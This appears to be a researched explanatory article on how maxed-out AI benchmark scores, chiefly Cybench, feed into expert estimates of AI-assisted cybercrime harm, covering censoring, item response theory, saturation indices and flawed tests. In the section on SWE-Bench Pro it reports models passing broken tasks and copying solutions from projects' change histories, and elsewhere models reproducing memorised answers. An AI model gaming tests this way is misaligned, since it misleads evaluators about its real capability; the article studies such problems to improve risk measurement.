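# Estimating the probability of harm from AI benchmark scores that have reached the maximum

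## How benchmark scores are turned into probabilities of harm

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score models, usually by the share of tasks a model solves. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, mostly to compare it with earlier models and with rivals. Some risk analysts also use the scores to help estimate how much damage criminals could do with AI in a year. They take a model's score on a test of, say, hacking skill, and ask experts how likely a certain harm would be if criminals had a model with that score. They then include the answers in their estimate.

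This works while scores still differ between models. Once a model solves every task, its score cannot rise further and gives only a lower bound on its ability (statisticians call this a censored observation). In 2026 the best models reached that point on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking tasks already used in published estimates of AI-assisted cybercrime.

### What a score records

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a convenient example because there is little room to dispute who solved which task. Its tasks come from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which security specialists break into deliberately flawed software to retrieve a secret string, the flag. One task, MOTP, is a small website protected by a one-time password. A file on the site exposes the username and password (both are "admin"), and the code that checks the one-time password has a bug that lets an attacker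 skip the check. A solver has to notice both flaws and combine them.

An AI agent, which is a language model with access to a command line, attempts each task. It issues commands one at a time and receives the output of each, until it submits an answer or reaches the turn limit, which Zhang and colleagues set at 15. It scores 1 for submitting the correct string, called the flag, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks, so an agent that finds the flag in five of 40 tasks scores 12.5%.

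Language models work partly at random, and a model that fails a task once may solve it on the next try. Testers therefore have to state how many attempts they allowed. Pass@1 is the average chance of solving a task in a single attempt. Pass@k is the expected share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If there are n tasks, the chance of success on task i is pᵢ, and the attempts are independent, then

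pass@1 = (1/n) × Σ pᵢ

pass@k = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

A model's pass@1 can be much lower than its pass@10 or pass@30. A hypothetical model with a 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt has a pass@1 of 10%, a pass@10 of about 65% and a pass@30 of about 96%. Models with the same pass@1 can also differ widely in pass@10. A model that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on both measures, while a model with a 50% chance on every task has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%.

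Whether the success rate over one attempt or over many matters more for risk depends on the attacker. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues for using many attempts because repetition "better captures the behavior of a motivated attacker". Someone who can try thirty times for a few dollars will do so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests) cautions, when discussing network attacks, that success over many attempts may be of little direct help to novices who need the model to do everything by itself. Real attacks also differ from contests, where the flag shows which attempt worked and failures have no consequences. An attacker on a live network may have no such check, and one failed attempt may alert the defenders.

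Testers use these scores to learn about a model's capability, which statisticians usually write as θ. They can't observe θ directly, and the scores also depend on the test conditions. When Zhang and colleagues gave two models three attempts per task and changed only the software between the model and the command line, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20%, while that of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10%.

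A score still carries information about θ because the tasks differ in difficulty. Cybench measures difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took in the original competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In the 2024 tests, no model working without hints solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes, while at least one attempt succeeded on 73% of the tasks at or below 11 minutes. The failures therefore showed where the models stood on the difficulty scale, far below the hardest tasks.

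### From a score to a probability of harm

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another one holds, or P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Suppose a town has 1,000 houses and burglars break into 20 of them in a year. Two hundred households leave a window open at night, and 12 of the 20 burgled houses are among these. The probability of a burglary is 2% for a house picked at random, but 12 out of 200, or 6%, for a house picked from those with an open window. The 6% is an average over all 200 houses. The probability for any one of them may be well above or below 6%, since an attic window and a ground-floor window both count as open.

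Analysts who ask about AI and crime want a probability of the same form, with the harm as A and the model's score as B. They seldom ask for it in one piece. A risk model breaks the harm into quantities that are easier to think about, called risk factors, and multiplies them:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) uses these four factors to model nine kinds of cyberattack. Suppose 50 criminal groups each try four attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. That makes 200 attempts, 10 successes and $2 million in losses a year.

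The 5% comes from multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps. Suppose the attackers get into the network half the time, reach the valuable machines in 40% of those cases, and lock the data before anyone notices in 25% of the cases where they reach the machines. The probability that all three steps succeed is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. Every probability after the first must be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the 25% has to be the chance of locking the data for attackers who have already reached the valuable machines.

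The figures so far assume the groups have no AI model. They are the baseline, and the change in any factor when attackers have the model is the uplift. If the model raises only the last step's chance of success from 25% to 40%, the overall chance of success rises from 5% to 8% and the yearly damage from $2 million to $3.2 million. If it also draws in ten more groups and lets every group make six attempts instead of four, there are 360 attempts and the damage comes to $5.76 million. The total nearly triples although no single factor doubles, because the factors are multiplied. Errors compound in the same way, so the accuracy of each estimate matters.

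Analysts can estimate the baseline from records, and Murray and colleagues draw on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. There is little or no data on attackers with a new AI model, so analysts then turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. In a Delphi study, a common form of elicitation, the experts make estimates, discuss their disagreements, and estimate again. They usually give a range with each estimate. A computer can then draw a value for every factor from those ranges, multiply the values, and repeat this many times to produce a spread of possible yearly damages.

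Researchers include benchmark scores in the questions they ask experts. Experts told only that "attackers have a powerful AI" will imagine different models, and a score gives them a common reference. Murray and colleagues asked for estimates conditional on results in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. They grant that capability is an "imperfect proxy" for risk, since attackers' behaviour and targets' defences matter too. The resulting mapping from scores to estimates can also be applied to later models, because anyone can run the benchmark on a new model and look up the estimate for its score. But once a model solves every task, any stronger model will get the same score and therefore the same estimate.

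### Cybench from 12.5% to 100%

In August 2024, models were still far from that last entry. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in one attempt. Accounts of the benchmark's history often start with GPT-4o, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher at the time, with 17.5%. Princeton HAL's leaderboard lists the same 17.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 25% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

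The rise came later in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. It solved 60% of tasks in a single attempt, according to Anthropic's system card for its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, while TakeOverBench lists it at 55%. With ten attempts per task, it scored 76.5%, about double the 35.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Anthropic's post on cyber defence. With thirty attempts it passed 80%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Comparing the 76.5% with the 17.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would wrongly suggest a fourfold jump in seven months, because the two figures allow different numbers of attempts.

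Secondary accounts disagree about the 100% score of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. AI World gives it as a pass@30 result and credits Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, with the first perfect score on single attempts. An online summary of the Mythos card, *Section 3*, gives Opus 4.6 a pass@1 of 100% as well. Both accounts have a basis in Anthropic's documents. In February, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had a pass@1 of 93% and reached 100% with 30 trials. In April, it published new figures and noted that the grading software had marked some successful submissions as wrong.

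Three successive system cards therefore give three different scores for Opus 4.5, although the model had not changed. The figures below are for single attempts. The April values for the two older models come from Anthropic's chart, as in *Section 3*.

| System card | Tasks run | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 (Anthropic) | 39 | 82% | – | – |
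| Opus 4.6, February 2026 (Anthropic) | 37 | 79% | 93% | – |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 (Anthropic; *Section 3*) | 35 | 89% | 100% | 100% |

The number of tasks shrank from card to card because Anthropic could not run some of them on its own infrastructure. A perfect score on 35 tasks is weaker evidence than one on 40, especially if the five missing tasks are hard. On the 35 tasks, the Mythos result is about as strong as it could be, because Anthropic ran each task ten times and the model succeeded in all 350 runs.

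A grader that rejects correct answers also lowers the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score a model can get in practice, to below 100%. Opus 4.6 fell 7 percentage points short of 100% in February, and some of that gap may have come from grading errors. If so, the model was closer to the ceiling than its published score suggested.

In February, before the correction, Opus 4.6 scored 93% on Cybench and Anthropic wrote that "we consider this evaluation to be saturated". A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Two months later, Anthropic judged Cybench "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities" and was considering whether to keep reporting results from capture-the-flag tests. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*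 (July 2026) that by late 2025 his company already considered public cybersecurity benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". "Useless" is too strong for risk estimation, because a perfect score still rules out a weak model and the benchmark still separates a model that scores 17.5% from one that scores 100%.

Cybench scores no longer distinguish Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, but there are good reasons to think the models differ. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks that require reproducing known vulnerabilities in real open-source software, Anthropic measured 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the public but restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, citing its improved hacking ability. An expert who estimates the probability of a harm "given a model that scores 100% on Cybench" therefore gives a single number for both models, although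 the true probabilities may differ.

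## What a perfect score says about a model's capability

### Censoring and its neighbours

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview get the same Cybench score for much the same reason that a man of 155 kg and a man of 190 kg get the same reading on a bathroom scale that stops at 150. The reading is still informative, since neither man can weigh 120 kg. Statisticians call an observation censored when they have a record of the case but know only that its value lies beyond some limit. If x is the true weight and c the highest reading, the scale shows

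y = min(x, c)

A reading below c gives the weight itself. A reading of c shows only that x is at least c.

Top-coding is easy to confuse with censoring. Suppose a clinic weighs 200 patients on a scale that reads up to 150 kg, and five of them exceed the limit. If the clinic keeps all 200 records and enters those five as "150 or more", its data are censored. If it has a better scale and knows every weight, but changes any weight above 150 to 150 before publishing the data, it has top-coded them. Statistical agencies do this with very high incomes so that readers cannot identify the people. Top-coded data are as informative as censored data if the reader knows about the limit. A reader who doesn't will conclude that five patients weigh exactly 150 kg.

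If the clinic deletes the five patients' records, it has truncated the data. The file now holds 195 records, and nothing in it shows that anyone is missing. Truncation loses more information than censoring, which preserves the number of cases above the limit. Benchmark data can go from censored to truncated. A developer that publishes a score of 100% gives readers a censored observation. If it stops reporting the benchmark once its models solve every task, later comparisons will include only models that failed at least one task.

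A ceiling effect occurs when an instrument's highest reading is too low for the group it measures, so many cases get that reading. If a scale's maximum is 150, it hardly matters that five patients out of 200 reach it, but in a clinic for severe obesity half the readings might be 150. *Clipped Matrix Completion* (Teshima, Xu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of five-star ratings. Someone who has given one product five stars and then finds a much better one can only give five stars again.

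The same paper shows how to treat such readings. Its method fills in a table of numbers, and where an entry is recorded at the limit of 10, it penalises estimates below 10 but not above it. In a small example, it estimated 15.9 for an entry recorded as 10 whose true value was 16. It could do so because it inferred the table's pattern from the entries below the limit. If every entry were at the limit, the method would have no data from which to infer that pattern. An analyst who knows only that several models each scored 100% has the same problem.

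### When a benchmark stops separating models

Saturation depends on both the benchmark and the group of models being compared. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from stagnation. In both cases the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, but in stagnation they are well below the highest score the benchmark seems to allow, so a better kind of model may spread them out again.

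To measure how closely the top scores have bunched together, they compare the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the noise in the scores:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of their difference, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. The index is 1 when the five models tie, 0.37 when the gap equals one standard error and 0.02 when it equals two. For a benchmark of n tasks, Akhtar and colleagues use

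SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

The usual formula for the standard error divides by n, the number of test items. The index uses the square root of n instead because its benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have almost no standard error. When all five models score 100%, the gap between their scores and the standard error are both zero. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and the index comes out at 1.

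Using the square root of the number of tasks changes the index a lot. On an invented benchmark of 400 tasks, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%. The formula treats the 400 tasks as 20, so the standard error is 9.5 percentage points and the index is 0.84, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. If the formula used all 400 tasks, the standard error would be 2.1 points and the index 0.03, which they class as low. When they made this change to their own data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated.

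With the square root, 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied had an index of 0.7 or higher, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or higher. Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those older than five years. That difference alone is not statistically significant, but age still mattered when the researchers fitted all the properties together. They suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed test, though their data can't establish the cause. Larger benchmarks had lower indices, partly because more tasks mean a smaller standard error, which makes R larger and the index lower.

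They found no difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and with private test data, and they warn designers against relying on secrecy. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, however, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

The index can also be high when scores are low. If the top five models on the invented 400-task benchmark scored between 30% and 32%, the index would be 0.98. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to four kinds of task and found that most writing benchmarks had a high index and a top score well below the maximum. The saturated mathematics benchmarks, whose answers a program can check, had top scores near 100%. Majumdar's explanation is that a model can't reliably produce the expected answer if that answer depends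 on information missing from the prompt, such as a reader's taste. Cybench is like the mathematics benchmarks because its tasks are scored by whether the submitted flag matches the correct one.

### The likelihood of a perfect score

The saturation index describes a group of models. To infer one model's capability θ from a perfect score, an analyst needs a theory of how θ produces scores. The theory for the bathroom scale is simple, since it shows the true weight up to 150 kg and shows 150 kg for anything heavier. A benchmark has no such sharp cut-off, because a middling model may solve every task by luck and an excellent one may fail an easy task.

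Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, handles this by giving every task a difficulty and every test taker a probability of solving it. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of solving task i is

P(solve task i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − bᵢ)))

where bᵢ is the task's difficulty, on the same scale as θ. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit higher, the chance is 73%, two units higher 88%, and four units higher 98%. The units are called logits, and each one multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

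*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) already uses this approach to estimate language models' ability, in a version where tasks also differ in how sharply the chance of success rises with θ. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a reason to take the simple version seriously. The total number of solved tasks captures everything the results reveal about ability only if the results follow the Rasch model. People who report only the share of solved tasks implicitly assume that they do.

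Now take a benchmark of five tasks with difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a model that solves all five. The likelihood of a value of θ is the probability that a model with that capability would produce this result. If the tasks are independent, it is the product of the five chances. For θ = 2 that is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.50 ≈ 0.30

The same calculation for other values gives:

| Capability θ | Likelihood of solving all five tasks |
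|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.996 |

The perfect score is strong evidence against low capability values, but it hardly distinguishes between high ones. A model at 2 is about 29 times as likely to get it as a model at 0. A model at 6 is only 1.2 times as likely to get it as a model at 4, and a model at 8 is only 1.03 times as likely as a model at 6.

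The usual way to estimate θ is to pick the value with the highest likelihood. In the Rasch model, this is the value at which the expected number of solved tasks equals the actual number. For a model that solved four of the five tasks, it is about 1.9. For a model that solved all five, no such value exists, because the expected number stays below five however large θ becomes. The likelihood keeps rising with θ, so the estimate is infinite. Wright (1986) pointed this out for school tests in *Bayes' Answer to Perfection*.

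A perfect score does set a lower limit on θ. At θ = 0.7 the chance of a perfect score is 5%, so an analyst can say with 95% confidence that θ is at least 0.7. This is well below 2, the difficulty of the hardest task, because a model with only a 20% chance of solving that task will sometimes solve it. A perfect score on more tasks raises the limit, to 3.3 with eight tasks at each of the five difficulties (40 in all).

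The number of attempts matters even more. If a model gets 30 independent attempts at each of the five tasks and needs only one success per task, a model at θ = 0 has a 0.98 probability of solving all five, compared with 0.01 when it gets one attempt at each. The lower limit drops from 0.7 to about −3. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misunderstands a task may misunderstand it all 30 times, so the true drop is smaller. The 100% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with 30 trials per task, therefore supports a much weaker claim about capability than 100% on single attempts would.

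The score doesn't provide a comparable upper limit. Suppose an analyst thinks beforehand that θ is equally likely to be 0, 2, 4 or 6. After a perfect score on the five tasks, the probability that it is 6 is 46%. If the analyst had also included 8 and 10 on the list, the probability of 6 or more would be 72%. The model's performance is the same in both cases, so the extra probability comes from the analyst's list.

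### Finite numbers for infinite estimates

Published tables nevertheless contain finite values of θ for perfect scores, because testing programs have to report something. *Handling Extreme Scores in Vertically Scaled Fixed-Length Computerized Adaptive Tests* (2022) compares several ways of choosing these values for school tests, including assigning a constant. According to the manual page *Extreme scores*, the Rasch analysis program Winsteps leaves perfect scorers out while it estimates the other values, then estimates theirs as if they had missed a fraction of a point. The manual page *EXTRSCORE= extreme score adjustment for extreme measures = 0.3* gives the default fraction as 0.3 and advises users to raise it if the extreme values "look too far away" on a chart.

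Wright's rule of thumb in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* (1998) is that a perfect score should lie at least one logit above the score one point below it, and that placing it more than 1.2 logits above requires a convincing reason. His earlier paper used Bayesian estimation, which combines the likelihood with a prior, the probabilities the analyst assigns beforehand to the different values of θ. The prior keeps the estimate finite by making very high values improbable.

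For the five-task example, these methods give quite different answers. The figures are worked out here for illustration.

| Method | Estimate of θ for five out of five |
|---|---|
| Highest likelihood | infinite |
| Bell-shaped prior, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.4 |
| Bell-shaped prior, mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 2.6 |
| Wright's rule of thumb | 2.9 to 3.1 |
| Subtracting 0.3 of a task (Winsteps' default) | 3.5 |
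| Subtracting 0.1 of a task | 4.7 |

With the narrow prior, the estimate for the model with a perfect score is lower than the 1.9 that maximum likelihood gives a model with one failure. Each of these values is acceptable as a convention, but they span more than three logits for reasons unrelated to the model.

Estimates from real data vary in the same way. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) reanalysed results from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, on a scale from 0 to 100% mastery. It placed people with perfect scores at 67%, 75% or 100%, depending on the estimation method.

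AI researchers make such choices too, sometimes without pointing them out. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* uses a prior, so a model that solves everything gets a finite ability that depends partly on that prior. *ZPD Detector* (2026), a method for choosing training data, searches for the ability with the highest likelihood, within limits set 30 logits beyond the easiest and hardest tasks. The likelihood for a perfect score has no peak, so the result depends on the rule for stopping the search. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development* (2026) uses a weighted likelihood, which gives finite estimates for perfect scores. An expert who is told that a model has "a capability of 3.5" should therefore first ask whether the model failed any tasks.

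### From 40 solved tasks to similar tasks

The lower limits above depend on task difficulties, which for most benchmarks nobody has estimated. A rougher limit needs only the number of tasks. Suppose the 40 tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and the model solves a share p of that pool. It will then solve all 40 with probability p⁴⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.93

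A score of 40 out of 40 supports, at 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 0.93 on similar tasks, because a model with any lower rate would get a perfect score less than one time in 20. A model that fails one similar task in 14 could still have a perfect score. For the 35 tasks on which Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, the lower limit is 0.92. To support a rate of at least 0.99, a model would need to solve every task in a benchmark of 299.

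Replacing the 40 in the formula with Mythos Preview's 350 successful runs, ten on each of 35 tasks, gives 0.99, but this figure applies only to the average success rate on those tasks. Suppose 5% of the tasks in the pool are completely beyond the model. The probability that a random sample of 35 includes none of them is 0.95³⁵, or about 17%. In that case, the model succeeds in all 350 runs, and running each task 100 times instead of ten would not reveal the weakness, because none of the 35 tasks tests it.

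Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size. For n tasks with m runs each, it is

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how closely runs of the same task agree. If they are unrelated (ρ = 0), the 350 runs count in full. If the first run settles the other nine (ρ = 1), they count as 35, and at ρ = 0.5 they count as 64. Most of what determines whether a model can pick a particular digital lock is the same on every try, so the true number is probably towards the low end.

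Repeated runs help to rule out luck. If a model succeeds in a single run of a task, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate on that task is at least 0.05. Ten successes in ten runs raise that lower bound to 0.74, which matters if an attacker gets only one try.

How far the figure of 0.93 applies depends on what counts as a "similar" task. Nobody drew the Cybench tasks at random from a pool of possible attacks. Tasks from the same competition often share authors and a style, so even for new contest tasks, the 40 probably count as somewhat fewer independent tasks. The figure has no direct meaning for attacks on a company's network.

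### Tests that reject correct answers

All the limits so far assume that a model passes a task if and only if it can do what the task requires. Audits of several well-known benchmarks have found many tasks for which this is false.

The most detailed audits concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI assembled in 2024 from bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI included it. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At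 least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

In about a third of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the report never mentioned. One test imports a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out.

The 59.4% flaw rate applies to tasks that OpenAI picked because a model kept failing them, so it is weak evidence about the other 362. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution can pass them, the highest honest score is about 84%, and a model that scores 81% is close to it. The 84% is rough because OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable, and some models may guess what a test requires.

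The FrontierMath benchmark of very hard mathematics problems had a similar defect. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected and 12 deleted problems, together 42% of the original 350. If correct answers earned no credit on problems with fatal errors, the ceiling of the old version may have been as low as two thirds, and nobody could have known this from the scores alone.

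CyberGym still showed a clear difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in April, but it may now be near its own ceiling. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports that several companies claim scores above 90%, and attributes some of the remaining failures to the test software and to mismatches between vulnerability descriptions and reference answers. depthfirst has an interest in this conclusion because it sells security software and is building a rival benchmark, but the defects it lists resemble those OpenAI found.

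With tests like these, the lower limit is still valid, though it may be lower than necessary. But they make it harder for the analyst to notice that a score is censored. In the five-task example, suppose the hardest task has a test that no correct answer passes. An extremely capable model then solves four of the five tasks and gets an estimate of 1.9, which looks like an ordinary measurement below the maximum. If the analyst discovers the flaw and removes the task, the same model has a perfect score on four tasks and its estimate is infinite. An analyst who treats only scores of 100% as censored will mistake the highest achievable score for an ordinary measurement on every benchmark whose ceiling is below 100%.

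*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* derives a check from the Rasch model, under which success on one task should correlate with success on the others. A task that strong models fail and weak models pass is therefore suspect. The check needs models' results to differ, so it works best on results from before the benchmark saturated.

### Passes without the ability

The lower limit may not hold if tests accept wrong answers or if answers have leaked to the model. SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI initially recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, had both problems. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that an automated review with human checks had found 200 of the tasks (27%) broken, while a panel of engineers had found 249 (34%). OpenAI withdrew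 its recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15 to 24%.

Most of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict or descriptions that were vague or misleading. But in some, the tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the automated review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

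These figures show that models were passing broken tasks. If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken, 531 are sound. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so even a model that passed every sound task must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lax tests can explain about 30 of these by the automated review's count, and more by the engineers' count. Models could have passed others by correctly guessing what a strict test required, or by copying solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded change histories.

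A model may also have seen the answers in training. OpenAI became suspicious of SWE-bench Verified when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had classed as almost impossible. One task requires a parameter named "edit_only" that the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the real project had added such a parameter around that version.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about each task over 15 turns, and checked that GPT-5 had not given the answers away. In some cases, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the task. Gemini 3 Flash repeated a task's description and fix in detail when given only the task's identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many of their passes came from memory, although OpenAI also found that models were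 more likely to solve tasks they had seen.

If a task's answer has leaked and the model knows it, the model passes whatever its capability, so the task contributes a factor of 1 to the likelihood at every value of θ. In the five-task example, suppose the answers to the two hardest tasks have leaked. The likelihood of a perfect score is then 0.32 at θ = 0 and 0.82 at θ = 2, so a perfect score favours the higher value by a factor of 2.6, down from 29 without the leak. If all five answers have leaked, the likelihood is 1 at every value of θ and the score provides no evidence about capability.

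How much a leak weakens the evidence depends on which answers leak. In the example, the two hardest tasks provided most of the evidence that the model was not weak. If the answers to the two easiest had leaked instead, the ratio would still be 20.

Some memorised material is useful to criminals, such as how to exploit an old flaw in widely used software, which can help someone attack companies that never installed the update. The secret string from a past hacking contest is useless outside that contest. Contestants often publish their solutions, so a perfect score on Cybench calls for the kind of check that OpenAI made. If the check showed that 20 of the 40 answers had leaked, the other 20 would support a success rate of at least 0.86 on similar tasks, compared with at least 0.93 for all 40. If it showed that about half had leaked but not which ones, the analyst would not know which passes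 to count.

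## What experts have estimated for models that solve every task

Even if every pass on Cybench is genuine, a perfect score gives only a lower limit on a model's capability. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have still published estimates of what criminals could do with a model that "saturates" the benchmark, from a small pilot in early 2025 and a much larger study at the end of that year. In both, they asked experts about a model that falls somewhat short of a perfect score.

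### The 2025 pilot

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) modelled a criminal group that breaks into a large American company with targeted phishing emails, installs malware, then steals data or money or demands a ransom. They asked experts about only one step, developing and deploying the malware, given that the phishing has worked. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated that the group had a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI. The experts had to assume that the group had full access to the model, so their estimates leave out the chance that a developer's safeguards stop the group.

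The experts were shown five Cybench tasks rather than benchmark scores. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest one the model could solve. The easiest, It Has Begun, requires finding a flag hidden in a malicious script. The hardest, Frog WAF, requires getting past a web firewall and running code on the server behind it.

The workshop took place online and lasted two hours. Each task got 15 minutes, with 7.5 for reading and a first estimate, 5 for discussion and 2.5 for a revised estimate. The researchers split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable. Of the 20 specialists they invited, seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question, leaving five. The means below are calculated from these five experts' revised estimates, which are in the paper's appendix.

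| Hardest task the model can solve | First solve time | Group A | Group B | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58% |

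The paper's summary gives 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for models that saturate Cybench. In government tests, the models of the time reliably solved most tasks with first solve times up to 32 minutes and few with longer times, so they fall between the first two rows.

Two of the five experts gave a final estimate of 38% for Frog WAF and three gave 70% or more, so none gave an estimate between 40% and 65%. The published range probably expresses uncertainty about the mean, which falls between these two groups. Anyone who reads the range as the spread of the experts' estimates will think the experts agreed far more than they did.

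### Why the two groups disagreed

Group A argued that many criminal gangs have little technical skill, so a model that solves complex problems would help them greatly. Group B argued that real malware development involves many connected problems at once, unlike the isolated puzzles in contests. They added that few people know how to use a language model effectively for such work.

The two groups disagree about the harm function h(θ), the probability of harm if attackers have a model of capability θ. Both considered the same hypothetical model but differed on what a gang could do with it. A harder benchmark that measured θ precisely would not settle that disagreement. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag tests won't help, and they recommend studies that directly measure how much a model improves people's performance.

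The five estimates are also less independent than they look, and are closer to two opinions than to five as evidence of what specialists in general believe. After discussing Just Another Pickle Jail, one member of Group A raised their estimate from 40% to 55%, closer to two colleagues' first estimates of 55% and 60%. In estimating for Frog WAF, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard the task was and more about whether it resembled a real network. Within each group, the final estimates for the hardest task differ by at most five percentage points.

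Two experts gave a lower estimate for Unbreakable than for Network Tools, although Unbreakable has the longer first solve time. These estimates are inconsistent if the model can solve every task up to the named one, because a model that can do more can't be less useful. One of the two experts explained that Unbreakable was more tedious than creative and that the earlier model could be more helpful for malware. That expert was judging the usefulness of the task itself and gave little weight to the model's ability to solve easier tasks.

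Experts at the workshop also asked whether the model could solve the task once or consistently, and in one attempt or several. The researchers noticed that participants were answering under different assumptions. The number of attempts alone can move the lower limit on capability by several logits, so two experts may have been picturing models with quite different capabilities. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

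### An exact level quoted for saturation

Four of the 40 tasks in Cybench are harder than Frog WAF, judged by first solve time. Three took around five hours and one took more than 24. Murray and colleagues left them out because they have less to do with malware. A model that solves Frog WAF and everything easier, but nothing harder, scores 36 out of 40, or 90%. The experts gave their estimates for this model, and the summary then applies them to models that saturate the benchmark.

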